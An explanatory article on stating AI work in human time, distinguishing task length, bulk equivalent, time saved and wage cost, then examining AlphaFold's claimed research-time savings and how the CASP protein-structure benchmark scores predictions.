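# Measuring AI by the human effort its work would have taken

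## What it means to state AI work in human time

People often describe what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do in terms of human time. They estimate how long people would have needed, without the system, to do a task it can carry out or a body of work it has produced. That estimate is the human-time equivalent of the work. Such estimates appear in company announcements, tests of programming skill, studies of office productivity and forecasts of how soon AI might do most jobs, and they range from seconds to hundreds of millions of years.

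Two such figures in circulation in 2026 measure different things. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, a measure developed by the AI testing organisation METR, as about 12 hours. This means that the model succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person that long. Google DeepMind says that the database of protein structures predicted by its AlphaFold system has potentially saved hundreds of millions of years of research time. The second figure is billions of times larger than the first, but the ratio is meaningless because METR's figure is the length of a single task at which the model is as likely to fail as to succeed, while Google DeepMind's is a total over some 200 million separate tasks.

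### Four quantities and a pile of invoices

Suppose a firm has 1,000 paper invoices to enter in its accounts, and a competent clerk needs 6 minutes for each. The firm gives the work to an AI system. At least four numbers could describe what happened.

Task length, $t$, is the human-time equivalent of one task, for a stated kind of person. Here $t$ is 6 minutes.

The bulk equivalent, $E$, adds up all the tasks done. If the system completes $n_i$ tasks of kind $i$, each of length $t_i$, then

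$$E=\sum_i n_i t_i$$

For the invoices this is 1,000 × 6 minutes, or 100 hours.

Time saved, $S$, is a difference between two amounts of human time:

$$S=H_0-H_1$$

$H_0$ is the human time the work would have taken without AI, and $H_1$ is the human time people spend on it with AI, including instructing, checking and repairing. Suppose the clerk spends an hour setting the system up and a minute checking each of the 1,000 invoices, finds 50 wrong entries, and redoes them by hand at 6 minutes each. Then $H_1$ is 60 + 1,000 + 300 minutes, a little under 23 hours, and the firm has saved about 77 hours. The machine's running time counts only if somebody sits and waits for it.

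The wage bill, $W$, is what an equal amount of human work would cost. It is the sum of each task's length multiplied by an hourly wage $w_i$.

$$W=\sum_i w_i n_i t_i$$

At 25 dollars an hour, entering the invoices by hand would cost 2,500 dollars. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to price the tasks in OpenAI's test of professional work across 44 occupations, multiplying each task's estimated completion time by the occupation's median hourly wage. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the same valuation to study how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. The result is a replacement cost. It does not show that anyone would have paid 2,500 dollars to have the invoices entered, or that the entries are worth that much now that a machine can make them cheaply.

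People confuse $E$ with $S$ more than any other pair, and the gap can be very wide. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure time savings, sets that beside the GDPval paper's own estimate for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Once an expert has to review each output and redo the failures, the work goes 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. The reason is simple enough to write down. Let $H$ be the expert's time for the task, $R$ the time to review the model's attempt, and $p$ the chance that the attempt is good enough. With one attempt per task, the expert spends on average

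$$R+(1-p)H$$

$R$ remains even if the model never fails, so the speed-up cannot exceed $H/R$. Lijo puts that limit at 3.6 for GPT-5 on these tasks. The limit for the invoices is 6, no matter how fast the software runs.

The bulk equivalent of 100 hours also does not show whether the system could do a job that takes one clerk 100 hours. The invoices are independent, so a thousand clerks could clear them in six minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not add up separate tasks in this way. Its explanatory notes count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as "a 1-hour task done 1000 times". METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. A comparable bookkeeping task would be finding out why three years of accounts do not balance.

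The bulk of work a system completes can far exceed the length of task it can handle. The system in the example gets 95% of invoices right, so it enters 950 of the 1,000 correctly, which would take a clerk 95 hours. If the same six-minute steps instead formed a chain, where each built on the last and a single error spoiled the result, the chance of getting through $k$ steps would be $0.95^k$, which drops to one half between the thirteenth and fourteenth step. The system would therefore have a 50% time horizon of about 80 minutes on such chained work. This example is simplified, since real systems catch some of their own errors and real steps are not equally risky. Still, running twice as many copies of the system would double its throughput, the number of invoices it completes in a day, without changing its time horizon.

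### What the figure has to specify

The length of a task in human time depends on who does it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared two groups on a small set of real repairs to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A repair that takes a maintainer one hour would therefore take a contractor 5 to 18 hours, and an AI that completes it looks more impressive if the contractor's time is used. METR uses the contractor's standard and advises readers to think of a new hire or a freelancer who comes to the task with little background. The workers it timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, compared with 14 years for the professionals who built the GDPval tasks.

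The choice of how to measure human time affects single numbers a good deal and trends less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's method leaves out, raises horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation.

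A description of the person being timed should include their tools and prior knowledge. METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and facilities as the AI agents. *Joules-to-GDP* keeps separate records for experts working alone and experts working with AI, and the second includes prompting, monitoring, correcting and waiting for output. Anyone who times people in 2026 has to state whether they worked with AI, because a professional working as usual may well be using it.

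A system's time horizon also depends on how good the work must be and how often the system must succeed. Kwa and colleagues found that requiring success 80% of the time instead of 50% made horizons four to six times shorter. Even the 50% is an average over tasks with very different success rates. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A stricter quality standard can also change the result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None of them met the standard the institute sets for an employee.

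Checking AI output improves its quality but reduces the time saved, and it is easy to report one and forget the other. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model to draft a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft unchecked and finishes in six, saving 28 more minutes but leaving the two errors for somebody else to find. Lijo proposes calculating how long an error must take to fix before skipping the check no longer saves time overall. In the invoice example, skipping the checks saves the clerk another 1,300 minutes but lets 50 wrong entries through, so it saves time overall only if a wrong entry takes less than 26 minutes on average to fix later.

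The last consideration is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster. Those with Anthropic's model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This 1.8-times speed-up is relative to an earlier AI model, so it doesn't establish how either group would have done with no AI.

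The work might also never have been done without the AI. If the invoices were ten years old and the firm had no intention of entering them, $H_0$ is zero. The bulk equivalent is still 100 hours, but the time saved is minus 23 hours, because the clerk spent 23 hours on work nobody had planned to do. The firm may still benefit from having the records, but it has not saved time. Besides the AlphaFold claim about time saved, there is a version about bulk. Google DeepMind (2025) has written that the structures would take hundreds of millions of years to solve experimentally, which doesn't assume that anyone would have tried.

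### Where forecasters got the idea

Forecasters began measuring AI in human time because they were unhappy with using a single threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people in every area. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposed a sliding scale, on which a system counts as a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. The AI has no time limit, though Ngo expected that a system able to do a task at all would seldom need much computing power for it.

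In Ngo's examples, a 1-second AGI has to beat people at tasks such as recognising objects in pictures and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. One-minute tasks include looking up facts and answering questions about a short text, and one-hour tasks include sitting exams, diagnosing patients and most other white-collar tasks. In a day, an expert can review a scientific paper or develop a new app. A 1-month AGI would have to outdo people at founding a startup or making novel scientific discoveries, and a 1-year AGI would have to outdo them at basically everything. In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs and close to being 1-minute AGIs.

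Ngo's reasons for thinking length matters so much were mostly about training. Staying coherent over a long stretch of work is hard even for people, longer tasks take a language model further from the text it learned from, and practice on long tasks requires more computing power and calendar time, so developers can gather less of it.

The scale stops at a year because Ngo claims that people can almost always split much longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, into parts that do not require a view of the whole. If that is right, the distinction between bulk and length blurs for the largest projects, since enough year-long pieces would add up to a proof of Fermat. Commenters on the post disputed early on whether a year covers everything people do. Ngo added a second variable to describe systems that surpass any individual. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working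 together on a task for time *t*, and by superintelligence Ngo typically means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. The product of *t* and *n* is an amount of labour, like a bulk equivalent, but matching that amount is not enough to meet the definition. A system that enters 1,000 invoices has matched 1,000 clerks working for six minutes, but only at one chore, and one that the clerks could do without working together.

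Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the proposal and note similar ideas in earlier work by Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. They turned the proposal into something they could measure, but gave up most of its breadth. Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks and requires a model to outperform most experts, while the time horizon covers a particular collection of mainly software tasks and requires a model to meet a set standard half the time. A 12-hour horizon is therefore far from enough to establish that a model is a 12-hour AGI.

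Human time appeals to forecasters partly because anyone can understand the result. Cotra, who works at METR, calls METR's approach the most useful framework for making test results intuitive, and also states forecasts in human time. In January 2026 Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March the best estimate was already about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. An outsider would have learned little from an equally wrong prediction that some test score would rise from 61% to 74%.

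Hours also have no upper limit, whereas scores on a fixed test stop at 100%. Kwa and colleagues complain that models now reach the top of each new test so quickly that the scores cannot be used to compare systems of very different ability. On their scale GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, has one of 110 minutes, so a single trend line can include both. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises the measure's influence, quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. In practice, the supply of long tasks limits what can be measured, and in May 2026 METR marked everything above 16 hours as unreliable on the tasks it then had. One of the original paper's main authors, in a 2026 METR note on the measure's limitations, sees a good argument that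 true AGI would have an infinite horizon, in which case the curve must bend upwards at some point, though nobody has much data on how sharply.

Difficulty for an AI does not rise evenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to work out how the two are related. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises roughly with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much easier step for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

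## AlphaFold's 200 million structures and the research years they are said to save

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. This shape, the protein's structure, largely determines what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can attach to it. Proteins are too small for an ordinary microscope, so laboratories work out their structures indirectly. A team first produces and purifies enough of the protein. In X-ray crystallography, it then grows the protein into crystals, fires X-rays at them and calculates the structure from the pattern of scattered rays. In cryo-electron microscopy, it freezes many copies in a thin film of ice and combines hundreds of thousands of images of single molecules. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) estimates that one structure takes months to years and costs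 roughly 100,000 to 300,000 dollars.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without a new experiment. It starts from the protein's sequence of amino acids, which biologists can read cheaply from DNA, and compares it with related sequences from other species. Positions that tend to change together probably lie close to each other in the folded protein. AlphaFold combines these clues with patterns learned from about 170,000 experimental structures and produces a structure in minutes. Its second version, AlphaFold 2, came close to experimental accuracy in 2020 in CASP, a blind test of prediction methods. Google DeepMind published some 365,000 predictions in July 2021 and extended the database a year later to over 200 million, covering nearly every catalogued protein. The company's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2022), in *AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe*, compared this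 total with the roughly 190,000 experimental structures then in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

### A billion years of PhDs

Google DeepMind claims on its AlphaFold page that the database has potentially saved "millions of dollars" and hundreds of millions of years of research time. An earlier version of the page, online in 2024, had trillions of dollars. "Millions" is probably a slip, since it would mean that a year of research was worth at most ten dollars.

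Other versions of the figure are higher. The technology news site VentureBeat attributed to DeepMind a claim that up to 1 billion years and trillions of dollars had been saved. In an article from the University of Cambridge, Hassabis called the work "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". A talk from DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, is titled *How AI Is Saving Billions of Years of Human Research Time* (2024).

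VentureBeat also reports DeepMind's assumptions that determining one structure can take a whole PhD and costs 100,000 dollars on average. At those rates, and with a PhD lasting about five years, 200 million structures would take one billion years of research and cost 20 trillion dollars.

$$200\ \text{million}\times 5\ \text{years}=1\ \text{billion years}$$

$$200\ \text{million}\times 100{,}000\ \text{dollars}=20\ \text{trillion dollars}$$

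The lower figure, hundreds of millions of years, requires only a year or two per structure. That fits *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), which says that determining a structure often took "a year or more".

*How many people in the world do research and development?* cites a UNESCO count of 7.8 million full-time researchers in 2013, which it describes as too low. If all of them, in every field, had worked only on determining protein structures, they would have needed 128 years to do a billion years of work. According to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*, the Protein Data Bank held 247,287 entries at the end of 2025, after more than fifty years of collecting, and laboratories deposited 20,974 that year. At that rate, 200 million structures would take about 9,500 years.

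The billion years is the length of a PhD multiplied by 200 million structures. Calling it time saved assumes that determining a structure takes as long as a PhD on average, that a prediction replaces the experiment, and that scientists would otherwise have determined all 200 million structures. Treating it as a measure of benefit to science also assumes that all the structures are equally valuable.

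### What a structure takes to determine

The price is about right. The Protein Structure Initiative, a high-throughput programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, spent roughly $66,000 to $138,000 on each structure it deposited, according to Mohnen and Gans.

An average of five years of work per structure is harder to believe. Spread over five years, 100,000 dollars would give a laboratory 20,000 a year to cover a researcher, materials and equipment. The output of busy laboratories also points to a shorter time. Mohnen and Gans's figures imply that the most productive tenth of laboratories deposited about eight structures a year each between 2017 and 2025. If each structure took one person five years, each laboratory would have needed 40 people doing nothing else.

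Most structures that laboratories deposit are easier to determine than a protein's first, though. In the same data, 88.5% of deposits are for proteins that already had a structure. The AlphaFold database consists almost entirely of proteins that had none, including many that experimenters avoid because they will not dissolve or crystallise. Even the Protein Structure Initiative deposited structures for fewer than 3% of its chosen targets. In the Google DeepMind podcast interview *AlphaFold* (2025), John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, recalls PhD theses that reported only progress towards a structure. So some of the 200 million structures would have taken much more work than one PhD, and every attempt to determine some others would have failed.

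On the other hand, nobody would determine every structure separately. Proteins that share more than 30% of their sequence almost always fold the same way, so biologists can model one from the structure of a close relative with little effort. Mohnen and Gans sort about 530,000 well-studied proteins into clusters of similar sequences and find that 19.5% of the clusters, some 24,800, contained at least one experimental structure by 2025. About 102,000 clusters had none. Determining one structure for each of these would take about half a million years, at five years per structure. Allowing five years for every protein, as the billion-year claim does, gives 2.6 million years for the same set. Models built from relatives would be rougher than AlphaFold's, but a sensible human programme would still have taken a fraction of the time that the billion-year claim implies.

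### What a prediction can replace

AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called the predicted local distance difference test (pLDDT), which estimates how accurate the structure is around that point. Users can usually rely on the protein's backbone where the score is above 70, and also on the side chains that branch off it where the score is above 90. Scores from 50 to 70 indicate low confidence, and a stretch below 50 typically has no fixed shape.

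The share of the database that passes depends on which proteins are counted. When Google DeepMind released its predictions for the human body's proteins, Fortune (2021) reported very high confidence for 36% and at least some confidence for 58%. Mohnen and Gans find a higher share in their set of 530,000 well-studied proteins from many species, where on average 87% of a protein's amino acids score 70 or above. The full database is nearly 400 times as large as that set, and AlphaFold tends to be less confident about proteins with few known relatives.

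AlphaFold's predictions can be wrong even where its confidence score is high. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes a comparison by Terwilliger and colleagues of about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones. Roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. Such errors may not bother a biologist who wants a protein's overall shape, but they matter to a chemist fitting a drug into a small pocket.

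Experiments also provide information that a single predicted shape does not. Proteins move, and many change shape when they attach to a drug, a metal or another protein. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts one default state of a protein on its own, whereas an experimenter can choose the conditions and see what shape the protein takes in them. Jumper adds that AlphaFold does not capture the effect of changing a single amino acid, which geneticists often want to know. Most experimental work is now work that AlphaFold 2 cannot do. In Mohnen and Gans's data, 79% of follow-up deposits, or about 70% of all deposits, show a new shape of a known protein or a molecule attached to it. The later AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but the 200 million structures came from AlphaFold 2.

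Laboratories did not do fewer experiments after 2021, which suggests that predictions have not replaced them. wwPDB's *Statistics For PDB Structures That Are Deposited And Processed By Year* list 13,983 experimental structures released in 2020, 15,296 in 2024 and 17,589 in 2025. Hill and Stein excluded near-duplicates and coronavirus proteins, which had raised the count during the pandemic, and found that laboratories deposited structures at the same rate as before AlphaFold, or slightly faster, up to early 2024. Over 60% of the last deposits in the sample came from data that teams had collected after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects.

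Hill and Stein warn that this could partly be habit. People who have spent years learning to crystallise proteins may keep doing it after it has stopped being useful. But leading journals have kept publishing the results at much the same rate, which suggests that other scientists still want them. *What are proteins?*, a page by EMBL-EBI, which hosts the database, describes prediction as a "complementary alternative" to experiment, which is more modest than the claim about research years requires.

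### Work that nobody had planned

The assumption that scientists would otherwise have determined all these structures is the furthest from true. Scientists were never going to determine most of the 200 million, just as the firm in section 1 never meant to enter its old invoices. Hill and Stein studied a curated set of about 550,000 proteins that biologists consider particularly relevant, including nearly all human proteins. Between 2017 and 2024, only 14% of them featured in even one paper that curators linked to the protein, excluding papers on structure. The more than 199 million other proteins in the database are generally more obscure.

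Laboratories released about 62,000 experimental structures from 2022 to 2025. Even if AlphaFold had made every one of those experiments unnecessary, at five years each, it would have saved about 308,000 years of work, or about a three-thousandth of the billion years claimed.

The claimed savings look equally strange when divided among the database's users. Google DeepMind counts over three million of them. If they saved 200 million years, the least that "hundreds of millions" can mean, the average user would have saved about 67 years, which is longer than a career. A billion years would be over 300 per user.

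The structures also vary widely in value. Before AlphaFold, experimenters had spent five decades on the proteins they most wanted to understand. One protein in Mohnen and Gans's sample has 684 experimental deposits, while about 95% had none before AlphaFold. Drug research is even more concentrated. Only 1% of the proteins in Hill and Stein's set appear in a large public database of tests on whether candidate drugs bind to them. A predicted structure for an unstudied protein may become valuable, but counting it at the price of a structure that a laboratory chose to pay for assumes it is already valuable.

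### The same arithmetic for a billion structures

In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, released a larger collection, the ESM Atlas. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that it contains 1.1 billion structures, which Biohub predicted with a model named ESMFold2. According to Biohub's *ESM Atlas*, the starting material was 6.8 billion distinct protein sequences from public databases. Most are metagenomic, meaning scientists found them by sequencing all the DNA in samples from soil, seawater and other environments.

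| Collection | Entries | Years, at 5 each | Dollars, at 100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank, end of 2025 | 247,287 | 1.2 million | 25 billion |
| AlphaFold database | 200 million | 1 billion | 20 trillion |
| ESM Atlas, predicted structures | 1.1 billion | 5.5 billion | 110 trillion |
| ESM Atlas, all sequences | 6.8 billion | 34 billion | 680 trillion |

On DeepMind's premises, Biohub has therefore saved 5.5 billion years of research, and could reach 34 billion by running its model on the rest of the sequences. These numbers grow as people sequence more DNA and use more computing power. Laboratories had no plans to crystallise a billion soil proteins even before the release. Adding the two totals together would also count any protein in both collections twice, although a laboratory would need to determine its structure only once.

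Scientists who commented on the atlas did not treat it as five times as valuable as AlphaFold's database. Christine Orengo, of University College London, thought it could help uncover new kinds of fold, but only after other researchers had evaluated the predictions. Martin Steinegger, of Seoul National University, wondered how well ESMFold2 would predict the structures of proteins very unlike the known ones, because the first ESMFold had not been especially good at unusual structures from metagenomic data. Sergey Ovchinnikov, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw the atlas as a supplement to the AlphaFold database. The added structures are mostly those that biologists know least about and whose predictions are hardest to trust, so the average value per structure has probably fallen as the count has grown.

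### What can be said for the figure

Hassabis and colleagues present their claim as an estimate of the work people would need to do to reproduce the database. Their number may be too high, but the total is still very large under more conservative assumptions. Suppose that a structure takes one year, that only half the predictions are good enough to use, and that laboratories could model four-fifths of those from related proteins. The remaining work would still take 20 million years, many times the effort behind all the structures in the Protein Data Bank.

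A better argument is that cheap predictions allow work that nobody would have attempted by experiment. In Jumper's example, two groups wanted to know which of about 2,000 candidate proteins on the surface of a sperm cell attaches to the egg. Testing them by determining structures, at a year and 100,000 dollars each, would have taken 2,000 years and cost 200 million dollars. The groups ran all of them through AlphaFold, which picked out one whose role was unknown, identified by Hill and Stein as Tmem81. Experiments supported the prediction. When researchers altered or removed the protein, sperm still reached the egg but could not fertilise it.

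Only one of the 2,000 candidates mattered, but the groups had to try them all to find it. The same argument applies to the whole database, since nobody can tell in advance which obscure protein will turn out to be important. This is the best answer to the complaint that most of the structures are worthless. But the two millennia still don't count as time saved, because without AlphaFold the groups would have looked for the protein some other way, or not at all. Their 2,000 predictions were also new ones, of proteins binding to each other, so even this success did not come from the 200 million structures in the database.

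### What changed in research after 2021

Google DeepMind's preferred evidence of a practical effect is a study by the Innovation Growth Lab. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, traced citations from three core AlphaFold papers through 5 million publications, patents and protein structures. They compared researchers who built on AlphaFold, directly or through one intermediate work, with ordinary structural biologists and with researchers who built on other recent advances in the field. They matched researchers on their records before adoption to make the groups more alike. Those who built on AlphaFold submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher than the ordinary structural biologists, but published only 2.5% more papers. The difference in structure submissions was bigger than for any of the other advances.

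This is an association, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot establish its cause. Well-funded and ambitious researchers may have taken up AlphaFold sooner. A citation is also weak evidence that someone uses the tool day to day. The Innovation Growth Lab did the study on commission, as an independent assessment with support from Google DeepMind. Hassabis and colleagues cite the result as an increase of over 40% in "novel" structures, but the study's figure is for all experimental structures, and their novelty is a separate finding.

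Experimenters who use X-ray crystallography often take a similar known structure as a first guess and adjust it until it fits their data, a shortcut known as molecular replacement. Before 2021, this was much harder for a protein without a close relative in the archive. Hill and Stein found that teams working on such proteins used the shortcut about 40 percentage points less often than teams whose protein had a relative. By early 2024, the gap was under ten points. Among teams that used the shortcut on proteins without relatives and named their starting structure, over half had begun from an AlphaFold prediction. The prediction saves some of the time spent on analysis, but the team still has to produce, purify and crystallise the protein.

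Two other studies from 2026 disagree about whether this has led experimenters to less familiar proteins. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts badly, before and after the release. Structure deposits rose by 41% for a protein with confident predictions along its whole length, but the increase came from further work on proteins that already had a structure. First structures did not become more common, and those that laboratories produced tended to be close to solved ones.

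Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from the field as a whole. The share of new structures that concerned novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after AlphaFold's release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. They group proteins that are at least 70% alike in sequence into clusters, and count a protein as novel if laboratories had not previously solved any protein in its cluster. A protein that is 50% identical to a solved one can therefore count as novel, although Mohnen and Gans would place it close to existing knowledge. Sun and colleagues also assume that the old trend would have continued without AlphaFold. It could have ended for other reasons, though they find the change mainly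 in papers that cite AlphaFold.

AlphaFold has probably had a modest effect on the total output of structures. Sun and colleagues found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers that cite AlphaFold 2. If AlphaFold caused the increase of nearly half that Ampudia Vicente and Richardson measured, and that increase applies to this fifth of the field's output, total output would be about 7% higher than without it. This estimate is rough because the two studies define users differently, but it is close to Jumper's guess that AlphaFold has made structural biology as a whole "maybe" 10% faster. Even at five years per structure, the structures deposited in 2025 represent about 105,000 years of work, so a 10% gain would save around 10,000 researcher-years annually, and saving a billion at that rate would take 100,000 years.

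Other biologists, who use structures but don't determine them, may have gained more. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one, for which a prediction added little. After the release, papers on the first group rose by 16 to 25% relative to the second, and by 35 to 40% in 2024 alone. Part of the increase could come from researchers switching from the second group to the first, but it still suggests that the lack of a structure had been holding research back.

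The same comparison shows no increase in early drug research, which Hill and Stein measured by tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. The estimates are noisy, and companies don't publish many of these tests. It may also be too early to see an increase, because researchers need evidence that a protein is involved in a disease before they look for a drug against it, and the new papers may be starting to provide that evidence. Jumper is fairly modest about how much structures can help drug development. A structure costs about $100,000 and a drug about $1 billion, so ten free structures would cut the cost of a drug by 0.1%. About 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials still fail.

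## CASP: blind prediction of protein structure as a benchmark

The number of structures in a database does not show whether they are right. Biologists trust AlphaFold largely because of its results in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories offer proteins whose structures they have worked out, or soon will, but have not published, and research groups around the world try to predict those structures. CASP is therefore a collection of prediction tasks in which entrants must state the result of a measurement before learning it.

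### How a round works

For its seventeenth round, CASP (2026) asked laboratories for structures they expected to make public before September. A laboratory that offers a structure as a target must keep it out of papers, preprints, conference talks and the Protein Data Bank until the entrants have finished their predictions. Volunteers supplied about 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds, by CASP's count.

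The organisers publish the amino-acid sequence of each target and set a deadline. Automatic prediction servers usually have 72 hours to answer, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, and teams of human experts have two weeks. A team can submit up to five models of each target and marks one as its first choice.

Some targets are complexes made of several chains. The organisers first release these targets without saying how many copies of each chain they contain, because a biologist studying a new complex may not know this either. They later release the same targets with the numbers.

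When the experimental coordinates arrive, independent assessors compare them with the submissions. The assessors may not compete in the part they judge, and entrants may not contact them directly. The organisers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that 110 research groups submitted over 128,000 predictions for 101 targets in CASP16, held in 2024.

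### From distances to scores

The usual score for a single chain is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from its true position. The distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and the central carbons of neighbouring amino acids are about 3.8 Å apart. If $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids within $d$ ångströms of the right place, then

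$$\mathrm{GDT\_TS}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

Take a chain of five amino acids whose errors are 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 3.5 and 9 Å. Two of the five are within 1 Å, three within 2 Å, four within 4 Å and the same four within 8 Å. The score is the average of 40, 60, 80 and 80, which is 65. (The real program looks for the best way to overlay the structures at each cut-off, which this example ignores.)

The fifth amino acid would lower the score by the same amount if it were 90 Å away instead of 9. This is useful because proteins often have a loose end that points in no particular direction, and averaging the distances would let that end give an otherwise good prediction a bad score. As a rule of thumb, a random structure scores about 20, one with roughly the right overall shape about 50, and one with nearly all the details right above 90.

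For complexes, assessors also need to know whether the chains touch in the right places. DockQ scores this on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{DockQ}=\frac{1}{3}\left(f+\frac{1}{1+(r/1.5)^2}+\frac{1}{1+(s/8.5)^2}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the share of true contacts between two chains that the prediction reproduces, $r$ is the typical error in ångströms around where the chains meet, and $s$ is the typical error of the smaller chain once the larger one is in position. A prediction with 60% of the contacts, an $r$ of 1.5 and an $s$ of 8.5 scores (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 0.53. By convention, a score above 0.23 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is high quality.

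Many complexes have several interfaces, and CASP weights each in proportion to the logarithm of half the number of amino acids involved, so an interface of 200 amino acids counts twice as much as one of 20. On 18 complexes from CASP16, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports an average DockQ of 0.51 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.45 for ESMFold2, the model behind the ESM Atlas.

### Results from 2020 to 2026

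In 2018, entrants got the overall fold of most proteins right for the first time. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 raised the median of the best GDT_TS for each target above 90. Many of its structures differed from the experimental ones by about as much as the experimental uncertainty. Accuracy on protein complexes made a similar jump in the next round, in 2022, after groups had adapted AlphaFold to them.

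By CASP16, predicting the structure of single proteins was no longer much of a challenge. Assessors found no domain, a part of a protein that folds as a unit, whose fold every entrant had missed. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call predicting such folds a nearly solved problem in *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*. Scores hardly rose between 2022 and 2024, although AlphaFold 3 came out in between. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions had reached the limit set by experimental error. For three targets, the predictions were good enough for an assessor to suggest corrections to the experimental structure.

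Some results on single chains were still poor. Across the 22 domains from the round listed in CASP's *3D structure evaluation*, the average score of the top 20 predictions ranges from 99 for an easy domain to 41 for a hard one only 123 amino acids long. But of the 21 units whose best score fell below 90, 18 came from proteins of at least 500 amino acids.

Complexes were much harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classifies more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. Many were antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise. An antibody and its target share no evolutionary history that AlphaFold could use to predict where they touch. One group, kozakovvajda, succeeded on over 60% of the antibody targets by combining extensive sampling with an older, physics-based method of fitting molecules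 together. The result is encouraging, but there were only eight such targets, so one more success or failure would have changed the rate by 12 points.

Drug companies supplied data on small molecules that attach to proteins. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran for comparison, placed these molecules better than any participating group. About half of its predictions were accurate to within roughly 1 Å, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider a realistic requirement for a chemist deciding what to make next. The cases were favourable, though, because the proteins were well-known drug targets and the Protein Data Bank already held similar complexes.

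Nobody could reliably predict how strongly the molecules bind, which matters at least as much in drug design. The rankings reached a Kendall's τ of only 0.42. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.42 means about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing. The predictions did not improve in a second attempt, when the organisers gave entrants the experimental structures of the complexes, so the entrants evidently needed something other than better structures.

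Results for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into complicated shapes, were poor unless a similar structure was already available. Machine learning did no better on RNA than older methods, probably because it had far fewer examples to learn from. Proteins that take on several shapes were also hard to predict. Assessors counted partial successes on five of ten such targets, but only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was accurate.

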